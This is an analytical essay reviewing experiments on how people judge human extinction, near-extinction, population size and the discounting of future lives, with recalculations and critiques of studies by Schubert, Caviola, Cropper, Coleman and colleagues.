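The German study comes closer to measuring willingness to harm others. People with a greater need for chaos were more likely to think political violence can be justified (*r* = 0.48) and to say they would break the law or support violence for their own group (*r* = 0.35). But these questions concern fighting a bad government or defending a group's rights, and someone can support both because they want people to live better lives. Many people who want to tear down institutions may not want bloodshed. PsyPost (2022) quotes researchers from the four-country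 study, who stressed that a considerable fraction imagine rebuilding society without violence.

Schönegger also gave participants dilemmas, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save several others. People who agreed more with antinatalism were more willing to sacrifice someone (*r* = 0.40). However, a person who would push the man is trying to keep more people alive.

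## Experiments comparing extinction with near-extinction

In studies of British adults, American adults and Oxford students, Schubert and colleagues found that most participants thought going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of humanity was a bigger change for the worse than going from 80% dead to 100%. The majority was smaller when the victims were zebras or when participants read a reminder that humanity might have a long future. When that future was described as a utopia, most participants judged the second change to be worse.

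The comparison comes from a thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second. He reasoned that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation lasted that long and its history were scaled to a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

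Parfit expected two groups to agree, for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would object to the enormous loss of possible happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world, and thinks the greatest achievements are still to come.

Schubert and colleagues changed the outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They left out nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify the cause. They say a participant finds extinction "uniquely bad" if going from 80% to 100% dead seems worse to the participant than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead.

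Someone who doesn't find extinction uniquely bad in this sense may still think it is the worst thing that could happen. Torres argues that catastrophes that cause extinction differ from others in kind, not only in degree. A participant could agree with this and still choose the step to near-extinction as the greater difference, because the question was only about the size of the differences in badness.

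### How much the future has to be worth

Suppose that *N* people are alive and that the rest of humanity's future is worth *V*, measured in present lives. Extinction costs *N* + *V*. Near-extinction costs 0.8*N*, if the survivors recover fully and the future is only delayed. The final step, from near-extinction to extinction, therefore costs 0.2*N* + *V*. It is greater than the step to near-extinction only if:

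0.2*N* + *V* > 0.8*N*, which means *V* > 0.6*N*

With about 8 billion people alive, the future must be worth more than 4.8 billion lives for extinction to be uniquely bad. About 130 million babies are born each year, and if the surviving fifth of humanity had children at the same rate per person, 4.8 billion people would be born in less than two centuries. Someone who values future lives as much as present ones can therefore find extinction uniquely bad without believing that humanity will colonize space.

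With Parfit's original 99%, the losses from the two steps are 0.99*N* and 0.01*N* + *V*, so the second is greater only if *V* exceeds 0.98*N*, or about 7.8 billion lives. Changing 99% to 80% therefore matters only for people who value the future at between 0.6 and 0.98 times the present population. Both thresholds are tiny compared with Bostrom's estimate of ten million billion future lives. Someone who accepts that estimate would judge the step to 80% greater only if they counted a future life as less than about one two-millionth of a present one.

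The calculation leaves out the survivors' misery. If living through the aftermath is as bad as losing *S* lives, the threshold rises to *V* > 0.6*N* + 2*S*. The misery counts twice because it makes near-extinction worse, which also brings it closer to extinction.

The assumption that humanity recovers matters even more. Suppose recovery has probability *r*, and without it the whole future is lost. Near-extinction then costs 0.8*N* + (1 − *r*)*V*, and the final step costs 0.2*N* + *rV*. The final step is greater only if:

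(2*r* − 1)*V* > 0.6*N*

If the chance of recovery is 75%, the future must be worth more than 1.2*N*. If the chance is 50% or less, the left side is zero or negative, so the final step cannot be greater, however valuable the future is. Even a person who cares enormously about humanity's future should then choose the step to near-extinction as the greater one, because most of the expected loss has happened by then. Schubert and colleagues did not tell the control group whether humanity would recover.

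### The British experiment

Schubert and colleagues randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. Everyone first ranked three outcomes from best to worst. Only people who ranked no catastrophe as best and the 100% catastrophe as worst were then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

| Version | People asked | Gave the expected ranking | Of these, found extinction uniquely bad |
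|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 257 | 213 (83%) | 50 (23%) |
| Zebras | 246 | 221 (90%) | 98 (44%) |
| Sterility | 252 | 208 (83%) | 97 (47%) |
| Reminder of the future | 248 | 193 (78%) | 97 (50%) |
| Utopia | 248 | 215 (87%) | 165 (77%) |

All four differences from the control group are too large to be due to chance. The paper's test statistics for zebras and utopia don't match the counts, but the correct values are larger, so the evidence is stronger than the paper reports.

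The zebra version tests whether people judge the step to near-extinction as the worse one because they feel for the victims. Schubert and colleagues expected participants to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans. The researchers chose zebras because losing them would affect people little, unlike losing pigs or dogs. The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad was nearly twice as large as in the human version, which fits the explanation that feeling for the victims influences people's judgments.

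However, self-interest could explain part of the change. Participants who read about 80% of humanity dying may imagine dying themselves or losing their family, which they have no reason to do when they read about zebras. People may also be more used to thinking of wild animals as species, because we usually talk about conservation in those terms.

In the sterility version, the catastrophe kills no one but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. If being made sterile is a tenth as bad as being killed, the future only has to be worth more than 0.06*N* for the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater loss. The share of participants who judged that step greater rose to 47%, about the same increase as in the zebra version.

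Sterility doesn't remove all of the immediate harm. If nobody can have children, the last people will grow old with no one younger to grow their food or nurse them. If a fifth of humanity is still fertile, there will be some younger people. Participants who thought of this had a reason unrelated to the lost future to find universal sterility much worse.

In the reminder version, which Schubert and colleagues call the salience condition, people read the same outcomes as the control group. The researchers then asked them to remember "the long-term consequences" (in bold type). They explained that humanity could have a long future if it doesn't go extinct, since it might recover even from a catastrophe that kills most people. In this condition, half of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

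In the 2018 talk, Schubert said that this reminder added no real information and only highlighted what people could have worked out themselves. But it was new information for anyone who had assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of humanity. By the arithmetic above, a change in someone's estimate of the chance of recovery can reverse their answer, even if they were thinking about the future all along.

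Participants in the utopia group read that humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. They also read that after the 80% catastrophe, humanity would return to its original size and then reach the same utopia, while extinction would mean that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 77%.

Unlike the reminder, the utopia version says that recovery is certain and that the future will be wonderful as well as long, and it mentions the loss of culture. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the quality of the future matters to people. It probably does, but the 27-point gap between the two groups doesn't separate the effect of quality from the effects of the other changes. Schubert called the utopia version "a very strong manipulation" and said that a weaker one might not have persuaded as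 many people.

A version of the experiment with an ordinary future and guaranteed recovery would help explain the control group's answers. If it gave nearly the same result as the utopia version, doubts about recovery would be the main reason for those answers. If it gave the same result as the reminder version, the quality of the future or the loss of culture would matter more than those doubts.

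### Americans, students and people who work on extinction risk

Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 American adults. They also ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

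| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The American results have the same general pattern, but the effect of sterility was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). The gap from the control group was 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost 10, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to about 20 points. It seems smaller than the 23-point effect in Britain, but the difference between the two countries is only just larger than chance would easily produce.

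The experiment does not explain why sterility would matter less to Americans. Some may have considered becoming unable to have children nearly as bad as death, in which case the sterility version would hardly reduce the immediate harm.

To recruit the people devoted to reducing existential risk, Schubert and colleagues used the newsletter and social media groups of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 control participants who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad, as did 35 of 37 in the utopia version. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

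People's answers match what they have chosen to care about, which is good evidence that the question measures something real. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motivation for trying to prevent it. But joining these groups could also lead people to this view. Members probably encounter arguments about humanity's long future, and some had probably seen Parfit's comparison before and knew which answer their community preferred. Following newcomers over time could show whether they already held the view when they joined.

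The same team ran all of these studies. Coleman and colleagues (2026), one of whom also co-wrote the 2019 paper, cite the earlier survey on whether extinction is bad but don't repeat the comparison of differences. They recommend that future research compare preventing extinction with preventing smaller catastrophes. ORI may provide an independent test, as its project covers public responses to both extinction and catastrophes that might lead to it.

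### Reflective people and quick answers

In both the British and the American experiment, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

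The effect is modest. Schubert and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.2 per point in the American sample. For Britain they print 1.6, but the coefficient beside it (0.15) gives 1.16, so 1.6 is probably a typing error. If the test had the usual three questions, and someone who gets them all wrong has a 40% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad, then someone who gets all three right would have a chance of about 51% in Britain and 56% in the United States.

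A possible explanation is that the question about extinction also has a tempting answer. The step to near-extinction kills 80% and the final step kills another 20%, so participants could choose the step to near-extinction by comparing these numbers, without thinking about the victims or the future. They could do this in all five versions, which might be why about half of people in the zebra, sterility and reminder groups still chose that step.

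Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought leads people to find extinction uniquely bad, while intuition leads them to the opposite answer. That is possible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to think harder. High scorers may also be better at mathematics or read the questions more carefully. Even if reflection does change people's answers, the new answers may not deserve more trust.

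A stronger test would ask some participants to explain their answer before giving it, or make others answer within a few seconds. Describing the catastrophes without percentages would also help, because participants couldn't then subtract one number from another.

### The people left out of the comparison

In the British control group, 44 of 257 people didn't give the expected ranking, so the researchers didn't ask them which difference was greater. Some may have been careless. Others may have thought extinction would be better than near-extinction because nobody would have to live in the ruins, or that a world without humans would be best.

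Leaving these people out makes sense, because someone who thinks extinction is better than near-extinction can't think that the final step makes things worse. But it weakens the protection that random assignment gives, because the version of the text people read influenced whether they stayed in the analysis.

The reminder group is the most worrying case, with the lowest share of expected rankings in both countries, 78% in Britain and 83% in the United States. The gap from the control group could be due to chance. But a reminder about humanity's long future might lead some pessimists to decide that such a future would be bad. They would then rank extinction higher and drop out of the sample, which would raise the share of the remaining participants who find extinction uniquely bad.

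Counting everyone in the British sample avoids this problem. If we treat anyone who gave another ranking as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the shares are:

- Control: 19%
- Zebras: 40%
- Sterility: 38%
- Reminder of the future: 39%
- Utopia: 67%

The effects are still large. Even if all 44 people left out of the control group had found extinction uniquely bad, and nobody left out of the other groups had, the control group's share would be only 37%, slightly below the lowest share among the other groups. So selection can't explain the direction of the British results, and it falls far short of explaining the effect of the utopia.

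Under the same extreme assumption, the share would be 29% in the American control condition and lower, at 26%, in the sterility condition. It would be 32% in the zebra condition, 33% in the reminder condition and 60% in the utopia condition.

Selection was strongest among the Oxford students. Only 66% of the control group gave the expected ranking, with no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, compared with 85% of the utopia group. This gap is too large to put down to chance. A third of the control students apparently disagreed with that ranking, and the promise of a utopia may have removed their reasons for disagreeing. But here too the utopia result holds under the extreme assumption, by 65% to 59%.

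The ranking question also filters out most random answers. Three outcomes have six possible orders, so a person answering at random has a one in six chance of giving the expected one. If all 44 people excluded from the British control group had answered at random, about nine others who did so would have passed, and four or five of the 50 people who found extinction uniquely bad would have chosen that answer by chance. Careless answers therefore can't account for much of the 23%.

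### Neglecting the future or giving it no weight

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws their attention to them. Alternatively, people may think of the lost future lives but not believe that they count. On that view, if the future's only value lies in the happiness of people who might never exist, *V* is zero, and the step to near-extinction is four times as large as the final one.

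The experiments allow a rough estimate of how many people fit each explanation. In Britain, 77% of the control group chose the step to near-extinction, compared with 50% of the reminder group. If the reminder didn't push anyone toward that answer, it changed the minds of about a third of the people who would otherwise have given it. The same calculation for the United States gives about a quarter.

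Describing a utopian future changed the answers of about 70% of these people in Britain and 59% in the United States. Someone who gives humanity's future no weight has no reason to change their answer after reading that it would be wonderful. So complete indifference can't be the main explanation for the control group's answers, unless many people switched only because they thought they were expected to.

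That worry is most serious for the reminder, which told people what to think about just before they answered. It is hard to ask participants to consider the long-term consequences without suggesting that these should matter. Some may have gone along with the suggestion without changing their view, and their answers would then reflect politeness rather than what they thought. An audience member asked Schubert whether the team had tried a prompt that draws attention to the suffering instead, and they hadn't considered it. If such a prompt lowered the share by as much as the reminder raised it, the control group's answer would look less like neglect of the long-term consequences and more like one of several answers that people can easily be talked into.

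In a post on an Oxford blog, Schubert also describes these judgments as relatively unstable, and suggests that small changes of wording may have especially large effects because the question is hard and most people haven't thought about it much. It is therefore risky to treat the 23% as the public's considered view. The 50% in the reminder group isn't a considered view either, since those participants had read only a few sentences about one side of the question.

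Some people may think and care about the future but discount it because it is uncertain. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ask whether people favour present problems partly because they prefer more certain outcomes. In the control version, the deaths were certain, but participants had to guess what the future would hold. The reminder described a long future as possible, and the utopia version made it certain. A preference for certainty could therefore explain part of the gap between those two groups, even among people who had always given future lives full weight.

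The people who still chose near-extinction in the utopia version are the most likely to reject the value of lost future lives. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, they made up 23% of the British and 33% of the Americans. Some of them may have compared 80 with 20, or not believed in the utopia. Others may think nothing could outweigh the deaths of billions of people already alive.

But people who switched don't necessarily count future lives either. They had read that all human knowledge and culture would disappear, and may have switched because of that, like the second of Parfit's two groups. In the conference poster by Coleman and colleagues, participants preferred a longer-lasting humanity even when the number of lives and total happiness were the same. The researchers planned to test whether this is because people find more meaning in their own lives when they know that humanity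 will continue.

These results suggest that many people care about humanity's future when they think about it and expect it to go well, but they don't show whether people care how many will live in it. An experiment could test this by asking different groups to imagine utopias that last equally long and have the same art and science, but have populations of either a million or ten billion. People who count future lives should be more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the population is larger, while population size should make no difference to people who care only about culture or the survival of the species.

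## Experiments on very large numbers and distant futures

Extinction could prevent a million future lives or ten million billion, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last. Research on other causes suggests that many people would judge the two losses similarly, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity.

### Saving birds from oil ponds

The best-known demonstration concerns migrating waterfowl. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Such harm has no market price, so economists estimate it by contingent valuation, in which they describe the damage in a survey and ask people how much they would pay to prevent it. Exxon funded research on whether the method is accurate, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported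 the results.

In 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia, and 1,205 people filled in a questionnaire about birds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Wire-net covers would protect the birds but raise prices for consumers. Each participant randomly received a version in which the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and wrote down how much their household would pay for them.

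| Birds saved | Answers used | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. With samples of this size, the true average for 200,000 birds could be up to about $37 higher than for 2,000, but it can't be close to a hundred times as high. A companion experiment on preventing either small oil spills or all oil spills gave similar results. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass such a simple test.

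The researchers discarded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or answered zero in protest (some thought the oil companies should pay). Exxon also stood to gain from evidence against the method, although one of the researchers has written that the company put no pressure on them.

### Why a larger number may not change the answer

One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and decide how much they would pay to prevent that. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Another is that the emotional response grows more and more slowly as the number of victims rises. Or people may have a fixed sum in mind for a good cause and offer it whatever the cause achieves.

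The bird results would require the emotional response to each additional bird to fade extremely fast. If offers are proportional to *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of birds, then a *b* of 1 means that people offer twice as much money for twice as many birds. An increase from $80 to $88 for a hundred times as many birds gives a *b* of only 0.02. If people judged human deaths by the same formula, losing ten million billion lives would seem only about a third worse than losing the eight billion people now alive.

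But whether the bird formula should be applied to extinction depends on which explanation is right. Someone who offers $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 to keep the same price per bird, and few households can afford that. A limited budget, like a fixed sum for good causes, restricts how much people will pay but not how bad they can think an outcome is.

Defenders of contingent valuation argue that well-designed studies find people willing to pay more for a larger amount of a good. Critics had said there were few tests with separate groups besides those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to these critics, counts more than 30 such tests.

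Each participant in the bird study saw only one number, which also made scope hard to judge. Without a comparison, it's difficult to know whether 20,000 birds is a lot. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, one of the researchers noted that shoppers can compare the alternatives before they buy. The foreword also cites a study in which people were more sensitive to scope when they could choose between different levels of damage, although this sensitivity was still generally hard to detect. Schubert and colleagues showed participants all three outcomes together in their extinction experiments, so scope insensitivity should be weaker there than in the bird study.

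### How many happy people it takes

Caviola and colleagues left money out and asked directly which populations are better. They ran nine experiments with 5,776 Americans in total.

In one experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people who were all either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, participants said about three quarters of the people had to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. They gave almost the same figure when everyone had both happy and unhappy times and they were asked what share of the time had to be happy.

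Because torture may be more intense than falling in love, the researchers ran a later experiment in which both feelings were mild and participants were told they were equally intense. The average requirement fell to about 61%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, weighing happiness and suffering equally, while others demanded a wide margin of happiness over suffering.

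The larger the future population, the more this disagreement would matter. Suppose that 70% of a very large future population were happy and 30% were equally intensely unhappy. Someone who required at least 61% to be happy would think that extinction prevented a great good, while someone who required at least 75% would think it prevented a great evil, even if the two agreed about every fact.

Caviola and colleagues also asked participants how much better or worse adding one person would make a world, on a scale from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.64 for an empty world and 4.74 for a world of ten billion people. Adding an extremely unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. Participants judged that the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it, and that both effects were smaller in the world of ten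 billion.

The pattern was stranger with larger populations. Another 789 people chose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

| Choice of population | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
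| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants wanted more happy lives when the numbers were small, but they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their wish to limit the number of unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. Scope insensitivity can't explain this, because their preferences changed with the numbers.

Concern about overcrowding is a likely reason. Caviola and colleagues told participants that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources, and excluded those who didn't accept this. But some of the remaining participants still mentioned crowding in their comments. People also preferred one billion inhabitants to ten billion when their lives were neither happy nor unhappy, which suggests that they dislike huge populations in general.

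The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, about one five-thousandth of the present world population. Participants may have assumed that other humans lived elsewhere, since the instructions didn't rule it out. Still, the answers suggest that pointing to the ten million billion people who would never live may not persuade the public that extinction is terrible.

The median ideal size for an unhappy civilisation was 100, but it should have been zero if only happiness and suffering mattered. The researchers suggest that people may want humanity to continue for its own sake. That would fit the preference for a longer-lasting humanity in the conference poster by Coleman and colleagues.

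### Average and total happiness

People care about both the total happiness in a population and the average happiness per person. When two populations had the same average, participants generally preferred more happy people and fewer unhappy ones. When the totals were equal, they preferred the higher average, for example 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 over 6,000 people at 40, on a scale from −100 to 100. Fewer than half of the participants in that experiment recognised that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly showed the same preference.

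Participants accepted a moderate drop in average happiness in exchange for a higher total, but not a large drop. They preferred 100,000 people at happiness level 90 to 1,000 people at level 100, and were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at level 70. At level 50, they preferred the 1,000 people. On average, they still did so when the larger population was a billion, which would have 500,000 times as much total happiness as the 1,000 people.

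The researchers randomly assigned some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Those who thought harder gave more weight to the total. This is better evidence about reflection than the link between test scores and answers in the extinction studies. But the researchers told people not to follow their first reaction "blindly", which may have hinted that it was wrong. The effect was also small, and even the reflective group slightly preferred the 1,000 very happy people to the billion.

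Participants tended to judge the larger of two miserable civilisations better, even though it contained more suffering. The smaller one had 1,000 people at level −100, the worst suffering imaginable. The larger one had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at level −90. The additional people nearly double the total suffering, from −100,000 to −190,000, but they raise the average level from −100 to −95. The preference was much stronger when the additional people were at −10. Telling participants to reflect weakened the preference only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance.

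Few people seem to hold as a principle that it is good to create new people whose lives are not worth living but who are less unhappy than average. When Caviola and colleagues asked about this in general terms, most answers were on the "bad" side of the scale. More than a third of participants (35%) rejected the idea in general and then favoured it in the concrete cases. They may have judged each civilisation as a whole without noticing that the larger one was the smaller one with more unhappy people added.

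The same habit could badly distort judgments about a huge future. Suppose that the eight billion people alive today have a happiness level of 50, and that ten million billion future people would have a level of 40. All of these lives would be well worth living, and humanity's total happiness would be about a million times as great with the future people as without them. But they would lower the average to almost exactly 40, so someone who looked only at the average would prefer extinction now. If people today were miserable, the same person would welcome an enormous future population that was only slightly less miserable.

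Only a minority of participants gave the most extreme average-based answer, so these conclusions don't describe most people. But they show why describing future lives as excellent may persuade people more than describing them as numerous. In the extinction experiments, the promise of a utopia had a much larger effect than a reminder that the future could be long.

### Lives today and lives in a century

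*Do people favour policies that protect future generations* points out that public policy often assumes people give their own welfare much more weight than that of future generations. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) measured this difference in the early 1990s through telephone surveys of Maryland, the Washington area and the whole United States, covering about 3,000 households in all. A typical question asked people to choose between two pollution-control programs that cost the same, one that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the terms to narrow down the point at which each person would switch programs.

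The table shows how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today, and the constant yearly discount rate that would produce each figure.

| Delay | Lives equal to one today | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 18% |
| 10 years | 3 | 12% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7% |
| 50 years | 11 | 5% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.9% |

To get the last rate, we take the hundredth root of 45, which is about 1.039, or 3.9% a year. Compounded over a thousand years, this rate makes one life today equal to 45^10, or about 3 × 10^16 lives, which is more than Bostrom's estimate of ten million billion future lives. Someone who discounted at this rate would rather save one person now than all of Bostrom's future people, if those people all lived a thousand years from now.

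The survey doesn't show that respondents hold that view. The yearly rate fell steadily as the delay grew, so there is no reason to think it would stay at 3.9% for another 900 years. Cropper and colleagues also fitted a curve on which the number of future lives equal to one life today grows roughly as *T*^0.8, where *T* is the delay in years. The curve gives about 39 lives after a century, close to the survey figure, and about 245 after a thousand years. A constant 3.9% rate gives a number more than a hundred trillion times larger at a thousand years. No respondent answered a question about a delay that long.

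Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the median doesn't show. 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in 100 years, while around 10% chose the future program even when it would save fewer lives.

### Discounting people or doubting the question

Many people who chose to save lives now gave reasons that don't imply future people matter less. In the Washington survey, Cropper and colleagues asked people who always made that choice why they did so. About 31% said technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which comes closer to saying that future lives matter less. The researchers acknowledge that people who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question.

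Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes between discounting a future program because it will do less good and discounting the good itself because it comes later. If medicine will probably save the future victims anyway, a program to save them does less good, so even an impartial person should choose a program that saves people now. Someone discounts future people's welfare only if they expect both programs to do equal good and still prefer the present one.

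Frederick had earlier given 401 people different versions of the question and found that the apparent discount rate depended heavily on the wording. Only some versions made people think of considerations such as uncertainty. In many versions, people showed no preference for the current generation. The ratio of 45 to 1 therefore reflects one way of asking the question. It may still predict how people would react to a real policy, since real policies also involve uncertainty and technological progress.

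Even a genuine preference for people alive today may have little to do with time. Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, space, social relation or likelihood, and people born a century from now are remote in several of these ways. They are strangers, nobody knows what their lives will be like, and they may never exist. Someone who cares more about family and compatriots than about strangers would favour people alive today even if they didn't care when people live, and so would someone with the preference for certainty that Law and colleagues ask about.

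The American surveys offer some evidence that social closeness affects people's choices. Respondents with children under 18 at home discounted lives saved in 25 years or more at a higher rate, but there was no clear difference for delays of five or ten years. Cropper and colleagues think parents may want to protect their children while they are still children. Discount rates also rose with age, which would fit with people partly considering their own chance of benefiting. However, the 40% of national respondents who said they had thought about the effects on themselves or their families were no more likely to choose saving lives in the present.

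A better test would compare strangers at different distances, such as people in another country today and people in one's own country a century from now. If respondents valued the two groups equally, social distance could explain the discounting without any additional effect of time. Having respondents rate their concern for each group separately would also help. In a forced choice, someone who cares deeply about both present and future people must choose between them, and may look like someone who cares about only one.

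### Applying the results to extinction

The experiments by Desvousges, Caviola, Cropper and their colleagues concern birds, imaginary civilisations and the victims of pollution, not human extinction. In the pollution surveys, future people would exist whichever program the government chose, whereas extinction would prevent any future people from existing. A person might value a life in 2150 as much as a life today and still see no loss if nobody is born to live it.

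Schubert and colleagues tested extinction itself but didn't vary how many people would live in the future. Coleman and colleagues varied the scale of a threat by asking about a city as well as the whole world.

Discounting could in principle explain why most people in the control groups thought near-extinction was the bigger step. If recovery is certain, the future has to be worth more than 4.8 billion present lives for extinction to be uniquely bad. Even if the current 130 million births a year continued forever, discounting each birth at 3.9% a year would make the whole future worth 130 million divided by 0.039, or about 3.3 billion present lives, which is below that threshold.

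With the other curve, the weight given to later births falls much more slowly. The future would pass the threshold if humanity survived for roughly 35,000 years, a tiny part of the billion years Parfit had in mind. The answers Cropper and colleagues collected are therefore compatible with either view of extinction. Discounting alone also can't easily explain why a short reminder of the long-term future changed so many answers.

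## How much priority and money people would give to preventing extinction

In two American samples, Coleman and colleagues found that most people agreed that preventing extinction should come before everything else when they judged it on its own, but placed it near the bottom when they had to rank it against healthcare or education.

In a 2022 survey, 62.7% of 185 participants agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In a 2024 survey by the same team, 251 people ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8).

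| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Participants disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which the average rank doesn't show. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, the largest of the eight. If equal numbers of people had put extinction in each of the eight places, the standard deviation would have been 2.29, so many participants must have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

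*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, who rated the government's efforts to prevent extinction on a scale from 0 (no resources) to 10 (the government's number one priority). The median participant placed current efforts at 2.5 and thought they should be at 6.2. A reader suspected that people would want more of almost anything on such a scale, and might have said the same about healthcare. Only one issue can be the top priority, but a question about a single issue lets people support it without giving anything up. The same doubt applies to a 2023 poll, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, in which 70% of American voters agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority.

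When Coleman and colleagues asked about money in 2022, the median participant thought that 2% of the world's income goes towards reducing extinction risk and that 11% should. It's hard to say whether 2% is an overestimate, because someone who thinks climate change could end humanity might count all spending on climate change. The 11% is slightly more than the world spends on healthcare, the issue that came first in the ranking. Participants didn't have to say what the world should give up to pay for it.

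### How likely extinction would have to be

The 2022 participants also said how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority, which Coleman and colleagues call the required likelihood. The median was 30% (40% in China), while the median American estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%. For 71.4% of the Americans, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate, which implies that they didn't think extinction was likely enough to make preventing it the highest priority.

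Of the 185 people in the sample, 62.7% agreed that preventing extinction should already be the highest priority. For those people, the likelihood of extinction needed to make it the highest priority should be no higher than their own estimate of that likelihood, but only 28.6% of the sample gave answers that met this condition. So at least 63 people, or 34% of the sample, contradicted themselves.

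Some participants may have taken the question about required likelihood to be about when governments would actually act. But in a later study, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be for participants to believe that preventing it *should* be the highest priority, and the median answer in the control group was still 22%.

These thresholds are far higher than expected value would imply. The world has about 8 billion people, 8,000 times as many as a city of one million. If we count only deaths, a 1 in 8,000 chance of losing everyone is as bad as the certain loss of the city. Someone who would make saving the city from otherwise certain destruction society's highest priority should therefore have a threshold for extinction of at most 0.0125%, assuming that both dangers are equally preventable. The median answer of 30% is 2,400 times as high, and including future generations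 would make the gap much wider.

### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments in early 2023 to see whether people would give extinction more priority if they thought about the stakes differently. In both, participants compared reducing extinction risks with healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, rating each comparison from −3 (strongly prioritize the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction). The researchers averaged the five ratings.

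In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Then all of the participants answered the same question about the death of everyone in the world.

In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, researchers gave half of the participants a 10- to 15-minute lesson on calculating expected value. One example was a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill so many thousands of people that preparing was worth the cost. Most participants (85.4%) solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to use the method for the questions about extinction.

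| | No city question | City question first | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median required likelihood | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Required likelihood above own estimate | 75.1% | 62.7% | 60.9% | 77.0% |
| Average priority of extinction | +0.54 | +0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The city question cut the median threshold by about half, but it had no clear effect on priorities. Coleman and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't mainly set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with their threshold.

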